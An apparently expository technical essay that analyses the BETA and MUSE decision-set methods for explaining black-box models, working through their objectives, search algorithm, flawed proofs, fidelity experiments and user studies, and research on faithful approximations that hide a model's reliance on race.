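Eight older smokers exercise, so they satisfy both the older-smokers rule and the older-exercisers rule. The formula for rule overlap counts each pair of rules in both orders, so it gives 16. In 2019, Lakkaraju and colleagues described this measure as the number of reasons beyond the first that the approximation offers for each case, which would give 8. The difference grows with the number of rules a case satisfies, because a case that satisfies m rules adds m(m − 1) to the formula's total and only m − 1 to the count they described.

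The number of predicates is eight because the formula counts each descriptor once for every rule beneath it. Only six appear on the page, where each descriptor is written once. This measure therefore does not reward grouping rules under a shared descriptor.

Feature overlap is zero because the descriptors use only age and the inner conditions use only smoking and exercise. If the older-smokers rule had the inner condition "age ≥ 65" instead, feature overlap would be 2. The formula compares every inner condition with every descriptor in the set, including descriptors it is not nested under. This creates a problem for the proof discussed below.

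### Errors per rule and errors per case

Counting the cases in which the approximation and the model differ requires first applying the tie-breaking function and the default label, so this count is not the same as disagreement. The older-smokers rule agrees with the model in 20 of its 22 cases, and the older-exercisers rule agrees in 18 of its 26, so the eight patients who satisfy both get the label "ill", which differs from the model's label for one of them. The ten older patients who neither smoke nor exercise satisfy no rule. The model labels eight of them healthy, so the default is "healthy", which differs from the model's label for the other two.

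The approximation differs from the model for ten patients, so its fidelity is 90%. The default label alone would reach 58%. The disagreement is 15 rather than ten because it includes seven errors by the older-exercisers rule that the tie-breaking function overrides, and leaves out the two errors made by the default.

Lakkaraju and colleagues define disagreement in words as the number of cases in which the two labels differ, which would be ten, but their formula adds up errors rule by rule. The algorithm therefore optimises the rule-by-rule total, while the reported fidelity figures are based on the number of cases. The two measures match only when every case satisfies exactly one rule.

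### Five terms and three limits

Let ND be the pool of candidate descriptors, DL the pool of candidate inner conditions, W the greatest width in either pool and N the number of cases. The algorithm looks for the set of triples with the highest value of λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + λ₃f₃ + λ₄f₄ + λ₅f₅, where the weights are nonnegative and

- f₁ = 2·W·|ND|·|DL| − number of predicates;
- f₂ = W·|ND|·|DL| − feature overlap;
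- f₃ = N·(|ND|·|DL|)² − rule overlap;
- f₄ = cover;
- f₅ = N·|ND|·|DL| − disagreement.

As in IDS, the large constants keep the score from going below zero. Without them, and with all weights equal to 1, the four rules in the example score 90 − 8 − 0 − 16 − 15 = 51, and the empty set scores 0.

The user also sets limits on size, width and the number of descriptors. In the MUSE experiments, the limits were 20 rules, 7 predicates and 5 descriptors. The width limit applies to the descriptor and the inner condition separately, so a single rule can contain up to 14 predicates.

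The two-level objective replaces the size penalty in IDS's seven-term objective with a hard limit and uses one term for overlap both within and between classes. It drops the term that rewarded having at least one rule for every class, so an approximation may have no rule for a label that the model rarely gives. IDS also rewarded covering a case with the correct label, whereas f₄ rewards coverage whether or not the label is correct. If f₄ and f₅ have equal weights, a rule that mislabels a previously uncovered case gains one point from f₄ and loses one from f₅, so the error scores the same as leaving the case uncovered.

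Lakkaraju and colleagues tuned the five weights on 5% of the data. They started every weight at 100 and lowered one at a time, holding the others fixed, until the approximation covered fewer than 95% of the cases, more than 5% of the cases satisfied several rules, or fidelity became too low. As printed, the fidelity condition applies when the labels differ in more than 85% of cases, but they presumably meant when the labels agree in fewer than 85%. The 2016 tuning of IDS had maximised AUC under similar conditions. This procedure has no measure to maximise, so it finds acceptable weights without searching for the best ones.

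### Delete, exchange, repeat

The search algorithm comes from *Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid and Knapsack Constraints* (Lee, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2009). Let n be the number of candidate triples, k the number of limits (here three) and δ a small positive number.

1. Start with the single rule that has the highest score.
2. **Delete:** remove a rule if the score without it is at least 1 + δ/n⁴ times as high.
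3. **Exchange:** add one rule from the pool and drop up to k rules from the set, if the result respects the limits and raises the score by the same factor.
4. When no deletion or exchange qualifies, store the set, take its rules out of the pool and start again with what remains. Do this k + 1 times in all.
5. Return the stored set with the highest score.

Suppose the search has reached the four rules in the example, which score 51. The older-exercisers rule adds 18 points for newly covered patients but subtracts 8 for disagreements, 2 for predicates and 16 for overlap, so deleting it raises the score to 59. Exchanging it for a rule for older non-smokers (age ≥ 50, smoker = no, healthy) raises the score to 82, because the resulting set covers all hundred patients with no overlap, 8 predicates and a disagreement of 10.

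This exchange does not change any patient's label. The older non-smokers who do not exercise got "healthy" by default before, and now they get it from a rule. Fidelity stays at 90%, and the score rises by 31 points only because the reasons are clearer. No decision set built from these three features can score higher than 82. The set gives each of the eight groups of patients the label that the model most often gives that group, which takes at least four rules with two predicates each.

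Lee and colleagues allow an exchange to add a rule without removing any, which is how the set grows. The pseudocode in both papers omits this option. Each exchange removes at least one rule for the one it adds, so a set that starts with one rule could never grow to two. The published approximations have several rules, so the program must have included the option.

Repeated rounds are needed because adding a rule can lower the score. Let C be the best possible set. Lee and colleagues first compare S, the result of one round, with the union of S and C, which may score much worse than C alone if the rules in S clash with those in C. But the sets from different rounds have no rules in common, so submodularity implies that the union with C cannot score much worse than C in every round. Adding up the comparisons from all the rounds shows that at least one of the stored sets is reasonably good.

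For k matroid constraints, a kind of limit explained below, the guarantee is 1/(k + 2 + 1/k + δ) of the highest possible score. With k = 3 and a very small δ, this is 3/16, or about 0.19, which Lakkaraju and colleagues round to 1/5 and call the best known guarantee for such problems. However, *A Tight Combinatorial Algorithm for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2012) had already listed an improvement by Lee, Sviridenko and Vondrák to 1/(k + 1 + 1/(k − 1) + ε), or about 0.22 for three constraints.

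The exchange step also takes a lot of computation. With 20 rules in the set, there are 1,351 ways to drop at most three of them. With a pool of 20,000 candidates, the search has to check about 27 million possible exchanges before it can stop.

### When the user names the features

If a user names some features, ND keeps only the conjunctions built entirely from those features. DL and the score do not change. Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to know how a model's predictions vary with exercise and smoking.

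If the doctor names those two features for the hundred invented patients, "age ≥ 50" and "age < 50" can no longer serve as descriptors. The best available set is now:

- If smoker = yes:
  - if age ≥ 50, then ill.
- If smoker = no:
  - if age ≥ 50, then healthy.
- If exercises = no:
  - if age < 50, then ill.
- If exercises = yes:
  - if age < 50, then healthy.

These are the four rules from the 82-point set with the inner and outer conditions swapped, so age is now in the inner conditions. The score is still 82 and every patient keeps the same label. Only the number of descriptors has changed, from two to four, which is within the limit of five. Without the doctor's request, the score would not have favored either arrangement.

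The new arrangement answers some questions more directly than others. The doctor can look under "smoker = yes" and see that the approximation labels older smokers ill, but there is no rule there for younger smokers. For a younger smoker who exercises, the doctor has to look under "exercises = yes". A patient can match both descriptors even though the complete rules do not overlap in this example.

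A doctor might prefer a separate heading for each of the four combinations of smoking and exercise, each with one rule for older patients and one for younger patients. That set would have eight rules and 24 predicates. It would give every patient the same label as the shorter version does, but score only 66. The algorithm would choose the shorter version because restricting ND determines which features a descriptor may use but does not require every descriptor to use all of them.

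Naming features can also make the approximation longer. Suppose the doctor names only smoking. Among patients under 50, the model's label depends mainly on exercise, so the set must have separate rules for younger patients who exercise and those who don't, under both "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no". The best set then has six rules and 16 predicates, and its score falls to 74, although fidelity is still 90%. Naming features only removes candidate sets, so it cannot raise the highest possible score.

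The feature-overlap term discourages reusing features from the descriptors in the inner conditions. Lakkaraju and colleagues write that it ensures these features stay out, but a penalty can't guarantee that. At equal weights, each shared feature lowers the objective by one point for every descriptor that contains it, and a rule can make up for that by correctly covering a few more patients.

### The limit on descriptors is not a matroid

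The guarantee requires the score to be nonnegative and submodular, and the limits to be matroids. A matroid is a family of allowed sets that includes the empty set and every subset of an allowed set. In addition, whenever A and B are allowed and B has more elements, some element of B that is not in A can be added to A to form another allowed set.

The limit on size is a matroid because a set with fewer than B rules always has room for one more. The limit on width is also a matroid because it only excludes certain candidates. The 2019 paper proves the third property for the limit on size, then states that the limits on width and on the number of descriptors also satisfy it.

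This is false for descriptors. Suppose the limit is two descriptors. Let A contain one rule under "age ≥ 50" and one under "age < 50", and let B contain three rules under "smoker = yes". Both sets are within the limit and B is larger, but adding any rule from B to A would give A a third descriptor. The same construction works for the limit of five in the MUSE experiments if A has one rule under each of five descriptors and B has six rules under a sixth.

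The failure affects the search as well as the proof. Lee and colleagues let an exchange drop at most k rules because, under the matroid property, adding one element never requires dropping more than one element for each constraint. But if a set has 20 rules, four under each of five descriptors, a rule with a new descriptor can enter only if all four rules under some old descriptor leave. An exchange can drop only three, so the search cannot add the new rule, however good it is, unless deletions happen to shrink one of the groups first.

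One repair is to run the search separately for each possible set of descriptors, using only the descriptors in that set. Also discarding overly wide candidates beforehand leaves the limit on size as the only constraint. That limit is a single matroid, for which the guarantee is 1/4. With 100 candidate descriptors, there are about 75 million ways to choose five, far too many to try. But when a user names two yes/no features, such as exercise and smoking, there are only eight possible descriptors (four with one predicate and four with two) and 56 ways to choose five.

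### Feature overlap breaks submodularity

The terms for predicates, rule overlap, cover and disagreement are submodular for the same reasons as their counterparts in IDS. A penalty term is submodular when the amount a given rule adds to the penalty never falls as the set grows.

Feature overlap does not meet this requirement, because the formula compares all descriptors with all inner conditions. Three rules are enough to show this:

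- **Older smokers:** (age ≥ 50, smoker = yes, ill)
- **Smokers who do not exercise:** (smoker = yes, exercises = no, ill)
- **Smokers who exercise:** (smoker = yes, exercises = yes, healthy)

A set containing only the older-smokers rule has a feature overlap of 0. Adding the rule for smokers who exercise raises it to 1, because the new descriptor, "smoker = yes", shares a feature with the inner condition of the older-smokers rule. If the starting set also contains the rule for smokers who do not exercise, that descriptor is already present and feature overlap is already 1, so adding the rule for smokers who exercise does not change it.

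Adding the same rule therefore lowers the feature-overlap score by one point in the smaller set and leaves it unchanged in the larger one. The other four terms cannot offset this difference because they change by the same amount in both cases. The two rules under "smoker = yes" share no patients, since one covers those who exercise and the other covers those who don't. The whole objective is therefore not submodular whenever feature overlap has a positive weight.

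The 2019 proof is wrong about ε′, which is how much more feature overlap a new rule adds to the larger set than to the smaller one. Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that ε′ is at least 0 because the new rule can only overlap with the extra rules in the larger set. But one of those extra rules may already have introduced the new rule's descriptor, in which case the descriptor's overlap has already been counted. In the example, ε′ is −1.

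Counting overlap only within each rule, as Σᵢ features in both qᵢ and sᵢ, repairs the proof, because each rule then adds a fixed amount regardless of the rest of the set. The new formula is more permissive, since it would let smoking serve as a descriptor in one group and as an inner condition in another without penalty. If a user has named the features for descriptors, a stricter alternative is to remove every conjunction that mentions them from DL. Descriptors and inner conditions then never share a feature, so feature overlap is always zero and the printed formula no longer breaks the proof.

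Both repairs are practical when a user names a few features, and together they would restore a guarantee of 1/4. That guarantee would still be weak evidence of the rules' quality, for the same reason that the 2/5 guarantee for IDS is.

Without the guarantee, the algorithm is still a usable heuristic. Every step it accepts raises the score and stays within the limits, and it stops only when no permitted deletion or exchange would raise the score by more than the threshold. That threshold is harmless here, unlike the one in Smooth Local Search, which could exclude every rule at equal weights. With 33,000 patients (roughly the size of the depression dataset), 100 conjunctions in each pool, two labels and δ = 1, a step has to raise the score by only about 0.00002 points.

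## What the first tests showed about fidelity, size and exploration, 2017 to 2019

The published proof of a guarantee for BETA and MUSE fails, so the case for both methods depends on experiments. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues ran the first experiments in 2017, using the records of about 33,000 people from an online health portal. Each record contains a person's medical history, symptoms and demographic details, and is labeled "depressed" or "healthy". The black-box model was a five-layer neural network.

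Lakkaraju and colleagues compared BETA with IDS and Bayesian decision lists, both of which learned from the network's labels instead of the true ones. They also compared it with LIME, using a selection of local models to represent the whole network, and with LIME-DS, a variant in which each local model is a small decision set. In 2019, they repeated the tests with MUSE, adding the bail and school datasets and several other kinds of black-box model, such as random forests. They give detailed results only for the depression network and say that the rest were similar.

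### Fidelity and the length of the rules

With an average of ten predicates per rule, BETA agreed with the network on about 85% of people. The other rule-based methods needed at least 20 predicates per rule to do as well. In the 2019 paper's version of this comparison, MUSE agreed on about 80%, and the other methods again needed at least 20 predicates to match it. The dataset, network depth and method are the same in both papers, and neither gives error margins. If the same test can give results five points apart, a five-point gap between two methods may mean little.

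Rules with ten predicates are also long. The published example for the depression network, which has descriptors for younger men and older women, averages only five predicates per rule, even counting those in the descriptors. Lakkaraju and colleagues do not report that example's fidelity. The approximation that reached 85% had rules about twice as long, so the example probably makes the method look more readable than it was at 85% fidelity.

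The figure of 20 predicates for the other methods is just as puzzling. IDS rules had averaged about three predicates on the medical data in 2016, and Lakkaraju and colleagues set the expected length of the Bayesian lists to seven. If they also counted the predicates of earlier rules, as they did in 2016, that could explain the figure for the lists but not for IDS.

Lakkaraju and colleagues plotted fidelity against the number of rules, and MUSE and IDS were the two best methods. They had argued in the 2017 paper that nesting would allow fewer and shorter rules, but MUSE's clear advantage over IDS was in having shorter rules.

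Neither paper reports how well the default label alone would match the network's labels. The long rules add very little if the network labels 80% of people healthy, but a great deal if it labels 50% healthy.

BETA and IDS both left only 2% to 5% of people without a rule, and only 1% to 2% satisfied several rules. These figures are low largely because Lakkaraju and colleagues tuned both methods to keep each figure within 5%. They count decision lists as covering everyone, because the final "else" applies to anyone the earlier rules miss. In 2016 they had counted 18% of patients as uncovered by a Bayesian decision list, so the two papers evidently treat the final "else" differently.

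The 2017 paper also reports that BETA reached 85% with five subspaces, while LIME needed about 20 local models. LIME does not specify which local model applies to which person, so Lakkaraju and colleagues must have added a method, not described in the paper, for assigning people to models. A different method could have given a different number.

### MUSE in another team's hands

In an outside comparison, Moradi and Samwald (2020) found similar fidelity for MUSE on tabular data but much lower fidelity on text. For *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, they wrote their own version of MUSE and tested it against LIME, their new method CIE (Confident Itemsets Explanation), and a simple greedy method that picks the most important features for each class.

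The table shows each method's fidelity, in per cent, when it is used to explain individual predictions. MUSE explains each prediction with the rules that the case satisfies. The first three rows are averages over a neural network, a support vector machine and gradient-boosted trees, and the last three are for a neural network that takes text as input.

| Data | MUSE | LIME | Greedy | CIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
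| Income | 87.4 | 84.7 | 76.4 | 90.4 |
| Defendants' risk scores | 86.6 | 82.0 | 75.4 | 90.1 |
| Thyroid disease | 81.9 | 88.3 | 73.2 | 88.0 |
| Types of question | 75.4 | 85.9 | 74.4 | 92.5 |
| Film reviews | 72.2 | 84.0 | 71.5 | 89.1 |
| Spam messages | 73.1 | 83.2 | 72.3 | 91.0 |

On text, MUSE did only about one point better than the greedy method. Moradi and Samwald blame its candidate rules, which come from frequent combinations of predicates. Frequent words are usually weak evidence of a text's class. CIE instead keeps a word or combination if it strongly indicates one class, however rarely it occurs. In the question dataset, for example, "sulfur" occurs in about 3% of the questions that the network assigns to the class "substance", and in no other questions. With 50 classes, that is almost certainly below 1% of all questions, so Apriori would discard the word at its usual minimum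 frequency.

When Moradi and Samwald grouped the rules by class and used them to label all the cases, MUSE scored 80% to 84% on the tables and 77% to 78% on text. It still did better than LIME on the income and risk-score tables and worse on the thyroid disease table. On text, LIME overtook MUSE once each class had 30 or more words.

Moradi and Samwald were promoting a competitor to MUSE, so their results on tabular data are more convincing as support for MUSE than they would be from a neutral source. Their results on text are weaker evidence against it, partly because they had to adapt MUSE to text themselves.

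### Smaller approximations when a user names features

To test the effect of letting users choose features, Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated the choices by drawing features at random, and averaged the results over 100 draws. IDS and Bayesian lists cannot take such choices as input, so the researchers built variants that first split the data by every combination of the chosen features' values, then learned separate rules for each group. Two yes/no features, such as exercise and smoking, give four groups.

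At equal fidelity, MUSE had 22.02% fewer rules than the IDS variant, and its rules were 17.53% shorter, so it used roughly a third fewer predicates in total. Compared with the variant of Bayesian lists, MUSE had 38.39% fewer rules, and its rules were 26.28% shorter.

Lakkaraju and colleagues attribute the reduction to choosing the subspaces and the rules together. But the variants had to cover every combination separately, while MUSE could use broader descriptors or leave some combinations out. In the earlier example of a hundred patients, separate headings for all four combinations of smoking and exercise doubled the number of rules without changing any patient's label. Some of the 22% reduction may therefore come from dropping an arrangement that a doctor would have wanted. Running IDS inside the subspaces that MUSE chose would have shown how much of the reduction comes from choosing them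 together with the rules.

Comparing groups can also be awkward because MUSE's rules need not use the same features in each subspace, as *Incremental XAI* (2024) points out. In the depression example, the rules for men under 50 mention past depression, while the rules for women aged 50 or over mention family history instead. The rules therefore don't show whether the network treats past depression differently in the two groups, although MUSE's main purpose was to show such differences.

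### Three small user studies

In the first user study, 33 people each saw one of three approximations of the depression network and answered five questions about it online. One question described a 65-year-old woman and asked whether, according to the approximation, one could be absolutely sure she was healthy, and if not, what else would have to be true. Another 11 people answered the same questions using customised approximations.

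| Approximation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| BETA/MUSE | 94.5% | 160.1 s |
| IDS | 89.2% | 231.1 s |
| Bayesian decision list | 83.7% | 368.5 s |
| BETA/MUSE, customised | 98.3% | 78.3 s |

The differences in accuracy are small. If the 33 people were split evenly, each group gave 55 answers, of which about 52 were correct with BETA, 49 with IDS and 46 with the list. The gap between BETA and IDS is about one standard error, and the gap between BETA and the list is less than two. The evidence is weaker still because five answers from the same person are not independent. Customisation added about two correct answers.

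The differences in time are much larger, but the papers do not report how much individual readers varied. The questions must also have been harder than the true/false ones in the 2016 student study, where readers of an IDS decision set took 28 seconds.

Nobody in the study explored anything, although the customised result is often the most interesting one for a method meant for exploration. When a question concerned a patient who smokes and does not exercise, the experimenters supplied an approximation with smoking and exercise in its descriptors. The 78.3 seconds therefore measure how quickly people read a view that the experimenters had already matched to the question. A real user would have to decide which features to name, wait for the search to run again, and perhaps try several views before finding a useful one. The 11 people also joined separately, so the comparison with the first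 group was not randomised.

Lakkaraju and colleagues had planned to test LIME with the same questions, but a few trial participants found them almost impossible to answer using its explanations. When they instead showed 12 people explanations from both MUSE and LIME and asked which they would rather use for such questions, all 12 chose MUSE.

Moradi and Samwald surveyed 20 researchers and postgraduate students in AI and related fields and got the opposite result. Each participant rated explanations of 18 individual predictions from 1 to 5 on criteria that included ease of understanding and relevance. CIE averaged 3.41, LIME 2.83 and MUSE 1.74. Even for tabular data, MUSE scored only 2.24. The two results are compatible, because the 12 people in the other survey had to reason about groups of patients, which LIME does not describe, while these 20 rated explanations of single predictions, which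 LIME was built to provide. Neither survey tested whether people understood the explanation they preferred.

### Understanding the rules and understanding the model

Lakkaraju and colleagues scored the answers against the approximation's logic. The 94.5% therefore measures how well people understood the rules, not how well they could predict the network. Someone who reads an 85%-faithful approximation perfectly will still be wrong about the network in 15% of cases.

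The wording "absolutely sure" makes this worse. In the example of a hundred patients, the older-smokers rule labels every smoker aged 50 or over "ill". A reader who is absolutely sure that a 60-year-old smoker gets this label would earn full marks, but the model labels two of the 22 older smokers healthy.

A rough calculation shows how the two kinds of error combine. Let a be the share of cases in which a reader works out the approximation's label correctly, and f the approximation's fidelity. With two labels and independent errors, the reader predicts the model correctly in a share of cases equal to

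a·f + (1 − a)(1 − f).

The second part covers cases where two errors cancel out. If the scores from the first user study also held for labelling individual patients, and all three approximations had a fidelity of 85%, readers would predict the network's label correctly 81% of the time with BETA, 77% with IDS and 74% with the list. The gap between BETA and the list would shrink from 11 points to less than eight.

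Other researchers have since measured this kind of understanding directly. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested how well people predicted a model's output before and after they saw explanations. People rated one type of explanation, which combined several others, among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions. High ratings, like the unanimous vote for MUSE, are therefore weak evidence of understanding.

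Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) report the closest recent test to BETA's setting in *Rules or Weights?*. They approximated neural networks with small decision trees, in which each path works as one rule, and asked people to predict the network's label. The full study had 340 participants, some of whom saw linear weights, or a mixture of rules and weights, instead of rules alone. The mushroom and wine data had six features each, and the researchers chose cases so that the tree agreed with the network on 90% of them.

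When people could see the tree, they predicted the network's output correctly in 78.7% of trials for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. Following the tree without mistakes would have given 90%, so reading errors lowered accuracy by another 11 to 15 points, even though the trees were only two or three levels deep and everyone had passed a comprehension test that 300 others failed. When people had to rely on their memory of the tree, they got 63.9% right on both datasets, compared with 50% for guessing.

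Bin Rawshan and colleagues also asked people to change one feature so that the network's label would flip. On the wine data, people who had learned from rules succeeded in 26.8% of trials, compared with 43.6% for those who had learned from weights. A simulation of the participants' reasoning suggested that the tree's thresholds were often in the wrong place. An approximation can agree with a network on most real cases and still put the boundary between two labels in a different place. This matters for BETA and MUSE too, since half of their sample question is about what would have to be true for the patient to get another label.

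Not every loss of faithfulness has a measurable effect on readers. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs with highlighted regions that supposedly determined a simulated AI's decision. They varied how much the highlighting overlapped with the region that actually determined it. People predicted the decisions less well at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A decision set with 85% fidelity could still mislead readers, because a rule that disagrees with the model gives them a wrong label, whereas a misplaced highlight still leaves them to judge the graph. Baer and colleagues also found that some people predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

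### What slows readers down

BETA and MUSE limit the number of rules and penalise predicates on the assumption that smaller sets are easier to read. One research group tested this in two studies, using hand-written decision sets. The sets described the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) asked people to check whether a recommendation for an alien was consistent with the rules. They recruited 600 people and analysed the answers of the 452 who did well enough on practice questions. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 and kept 367. They also asked people to predict a recommendation, or to say whether a change in the alien's situation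 would alter the answer.

The table shows the estimated change in response time, in seconds. Each range covers the food and medical versions.

| Change to the decision set | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| one more line | +3.3 to +3.8 | +1.0 to +1.2 |
| one more term in each output | +1.3 to +1.7 | +1.6 to +2.4 |
| one more new concept | +4.6 to +8.4 | +5.9 to +6.0 |
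| concepts written out in place, not defined separately | −11.8 to −15.3 | −7.9 to −13.0 |
| one more repetition of the input conditions | +2.1 to +2.4 | +0.9 to +1.9 |

A new concept here is a name for a combination of conditions, such as "windy" for "checking the news or coughing". People were faster when the conditions were written out in full wherever they applied than when such names replaced them, although both groups of researchers had expected the names to help. The effect of repetition in the 2019 study was too small to distinguish from chance.

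Longer sets mostly slowed participants down and hardly affected their accuracy. This is partly because participants knew that accuracy came first, and people who made many mistakes on the practice questions had been excluded. The type of question mattered more. In the 2019 study, questions about the effect of a change took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than prediction questions, and people got them wrong more often.

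These results support limiting the number of rules, at least for readers in a hurry. They give less support to MUSE's feature-overlap penalty, since repeating a condition made little difference to readers. Neither study tested nested rules. Readers have to combine a subspace descriptor with conditions on another line, as they do with a separately defined concept, but the descriptor sits directly above those conditions, so it should be easier to find.

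The layout of a decision set can also matter as much as its length. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, showed 338 people the same 18 rules in different formats. Lining up the features in columns saved 18 to 19 seconds on one kind of question, which took over 40 seconds with ordinary text, and accuracy stayed close to 100%. It saved 7 to 11 seconds on a second kind.

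One group of people saw BETA's rules grouped under headings, and another saw the IDS rules as a flat list, so layout could explain part of the 71-second difference per question between BETA and IDS. The rules themselves also differed. Showing the same rules in both formats would separate the effect of the headings from that of the learning algorithm.

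## Faithful approximations that mislead their readers, 2019 to 2020

The user studies of BETA and MUSE measured how well people could work out labels from the rules. Many readers also want to know which features a model relies on, to decide whether to trust it. Fidelity does not measure this, because it compares only labels, and two models can give the same labels while relying on different features.

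Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, give a simple example. Each case has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal. Their shared value follows a normal distribution with mean 0, and the true label is 1 if the value is at least 0. The model and the approximation look at different features:

- the model B gives 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise;
- the approximation E gives 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

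E and the model agree in every case that can occur, so fidelity is 100%. Suppose x₂ is a feature that the model should not use, such as race, and x₁ is one that people find acceptable. Someone who read E would approve of a model that relies entirely on the prohibited feature.

More data from the same population would never reveal the difference between the approximation and the model. An artificial case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 would reveal it, because the approximation gives 1 and the model gives 0, but MUSE calculates fidelity only from recorded cases. The difference would also appear in a new population where the two features were less closely related, which is one reason researchers later tried to fit approximations that stay faithful when the data change.

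### How permitted features stand in for a prohibited one

Real features are rarely identical, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved a more general theorem. They assume that a reader wants an explanation to include some features (desired), wants it to leave out others (prohibited), and is indifferent to the rest. A model or approximation is acceptable if it includes the desired features and leaves out the prohibited ones. The reader trusts a black-box model after seeing an acceptable approximation that disagrees with the model in at most a share ε₊ of cases. Such an approximation is "potentially misleading" if the model itself is not acceptable.

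Let L(f, g) be the share of cases in which f and g give different labels. The theorem adds up three quantities:

- L(E, B), the error of the best approximation E when it may use any feature;
- ε_R = L(B₊, B), where B₊ is the best acceptable substitute for the model B, and may be as complicated as B;
- ε_A = L(E₊, B₊) − L(E′, B₊), where E₊ is the best acceptable approximation of B₊ and E′ is its best approximation of any kind.

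If L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊, then E₊ is potentially misleading.

The restriction error ε_R is small when the permitted features contain enough information to reconstruct the prohibited ones, as postcodes often do for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani expect ε_A to be small too, since B₊ doesn't use the prohibited features and a good approximation of it shouldn't need them. Suppose a reader demands 90% fidelity, so ε₊ is 10%. If L(E, B) is 3%, ε_R is 3% and ε_A is 1%, the sum is exactly 10%, and an approximation exists that would satisfy this reader and mislead them.

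The proof needs only one fact: if f and g differ on a case, any third function differs from at least one of them. It follows that

L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E₊, B₊) + ε_R = L(E′, B₊) + ε_A + ε_R ≤ L(E, B₊) + ε_A + ε_R ≤ L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A.

(The published proof reverses the sign of ε_A and ends up bounding L(E, B) instead of L(E₊, B). The steps above repair it.)

The condition can hold even if no permitted feature is correlated with the prohibited one, because ε_R counts labels and is also small when the prohibited feature seldom changes a label. Suppose 5% of defendants belong to a minority, and the model gives 40% of them a different label because of their race. That is 2% of all defendants, so an approximation that ignored race could still have a fidelity of 98%.

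### A biased bail model and 41 law students

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such approximations mislead people. They used the records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, each record with 37 features. A defendant counted as "risky" if he or she fled or committed a new crime.

47 law students marked the features that a model should use and those it should leave out. They most often rejected race and gender, and most often approved previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students most often approved. It was 83.28% accurate. One of its rules labels African American men who do not pay rent "risky".

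The classifier was itself a two-level decision set, so participants could read it directly. Lakkaraju and Bastani approximated it with a modified version of MUSE. They removed from the candidate pools every condition that mentioned a prohibited feature, and added an objective term that rewards the use of desired features. By varying which features counted as prohibited or desired, they produced three approximations.

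Forty-one of the students then saw either the classifier or one of the approximations, together with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it. The instructions warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

| Shown to students | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Fidelity | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
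| Approximation 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Approximation 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Approximation 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The paper does not give the group sizes, but the percentages fit 1 of 11, 7 of 10, 1 of 10 and 8 of 9 students. Those groups would include 40 of the 41 students. With groups this small, the 95% confidence intervals are very wide: below 1% to 41% for the classifier, 35% to 93% for approximation 1, and 52% to almost 100% for approximation 3.

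The main result is still clear, because chance would almost never produce so large a gap. On these counts, 15 of the 19 students who saw no mention of race or gender trusted the model, compared with 2 of the 21 who saw these features mentioned. The evidence for the finer comparisons is much weaker. The rise from 70% to 88% when the desired features appear is a difference of one or two people. Lakkaraju and Bastani also report that approximation 3 made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, but only one student trusted the classifier after reading the classifier itself. If two had, the ratio would have been 4.9.

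High fidelity was easier to reach here than usual because one two-level decision set was approximating another, whereas MUSE and BETA had matched a neural network in only 80% to 85% of cases. At 98.2% fidelity, the two decision sets still gave different labels to about 140 of the roughly 8,000 defendants in the test data. Lakkaraju and Bastani don't report how these disagreements were distributed, so many of them could have involved defendants from one racial group.

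The students' written reasons confirm that they mostly looked for race and gender. This habit can also lead people to condemn a model that does not use race. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the tool's scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The presence or absence of race in an approximation therefore doesn't prove whether the model uses it.

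### Letting readers ask about race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest exploration as a remedy. A judge worried about race and gender can choose them as the features for MUSE's subspace descriptors. The six students who had not taken part in the trust study explored the classifier this way, and only one of them (16.7%) trusted it. That share is close to the 9.1% who trusted it after reading its actual rules.

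Six people are too few to estimate a rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to 64%. Lakkaraju and Bastani do not report how they chose the six or what the students asked. All six had also taken the survey about prohibited features, so they had recently thought about which features to look for.

The study also lacked a comparison with a model that ignores race. When a user names race, it appears in the descriptors whether or not the model uses it. In the two-feature example, naming x₂ would produce rules headed by x₂ with perfect fidelity, even if the model used only x₁. Since nearly all the students who saw race in approximation 2 distrusted the model, the six may have reacted to the word "race" rather than to anything they discovered about the model. Letting another group explore a classifier that did not use race would have shown whether exploration helps people distinguish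 models that use race from models that don't.

Exploration also requires a user who knows what to ask. With 37 features, there are 666 pairs to choose from, and a user may not suspect that home ownership, for example, is a proxy for race.

The supplier of the tool has to be honest too. The bail experiment shows how easily a supplier could rig MUSE, because once someone deletes race from the candidate pools, no query can bring it back. Selection can also be subtler. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied explanations that tell people what change would have reversed a decision. In their invented example, a lender tells a rejected woman that she needed a higher income and two more years of work, but not that being a man would have been enough.

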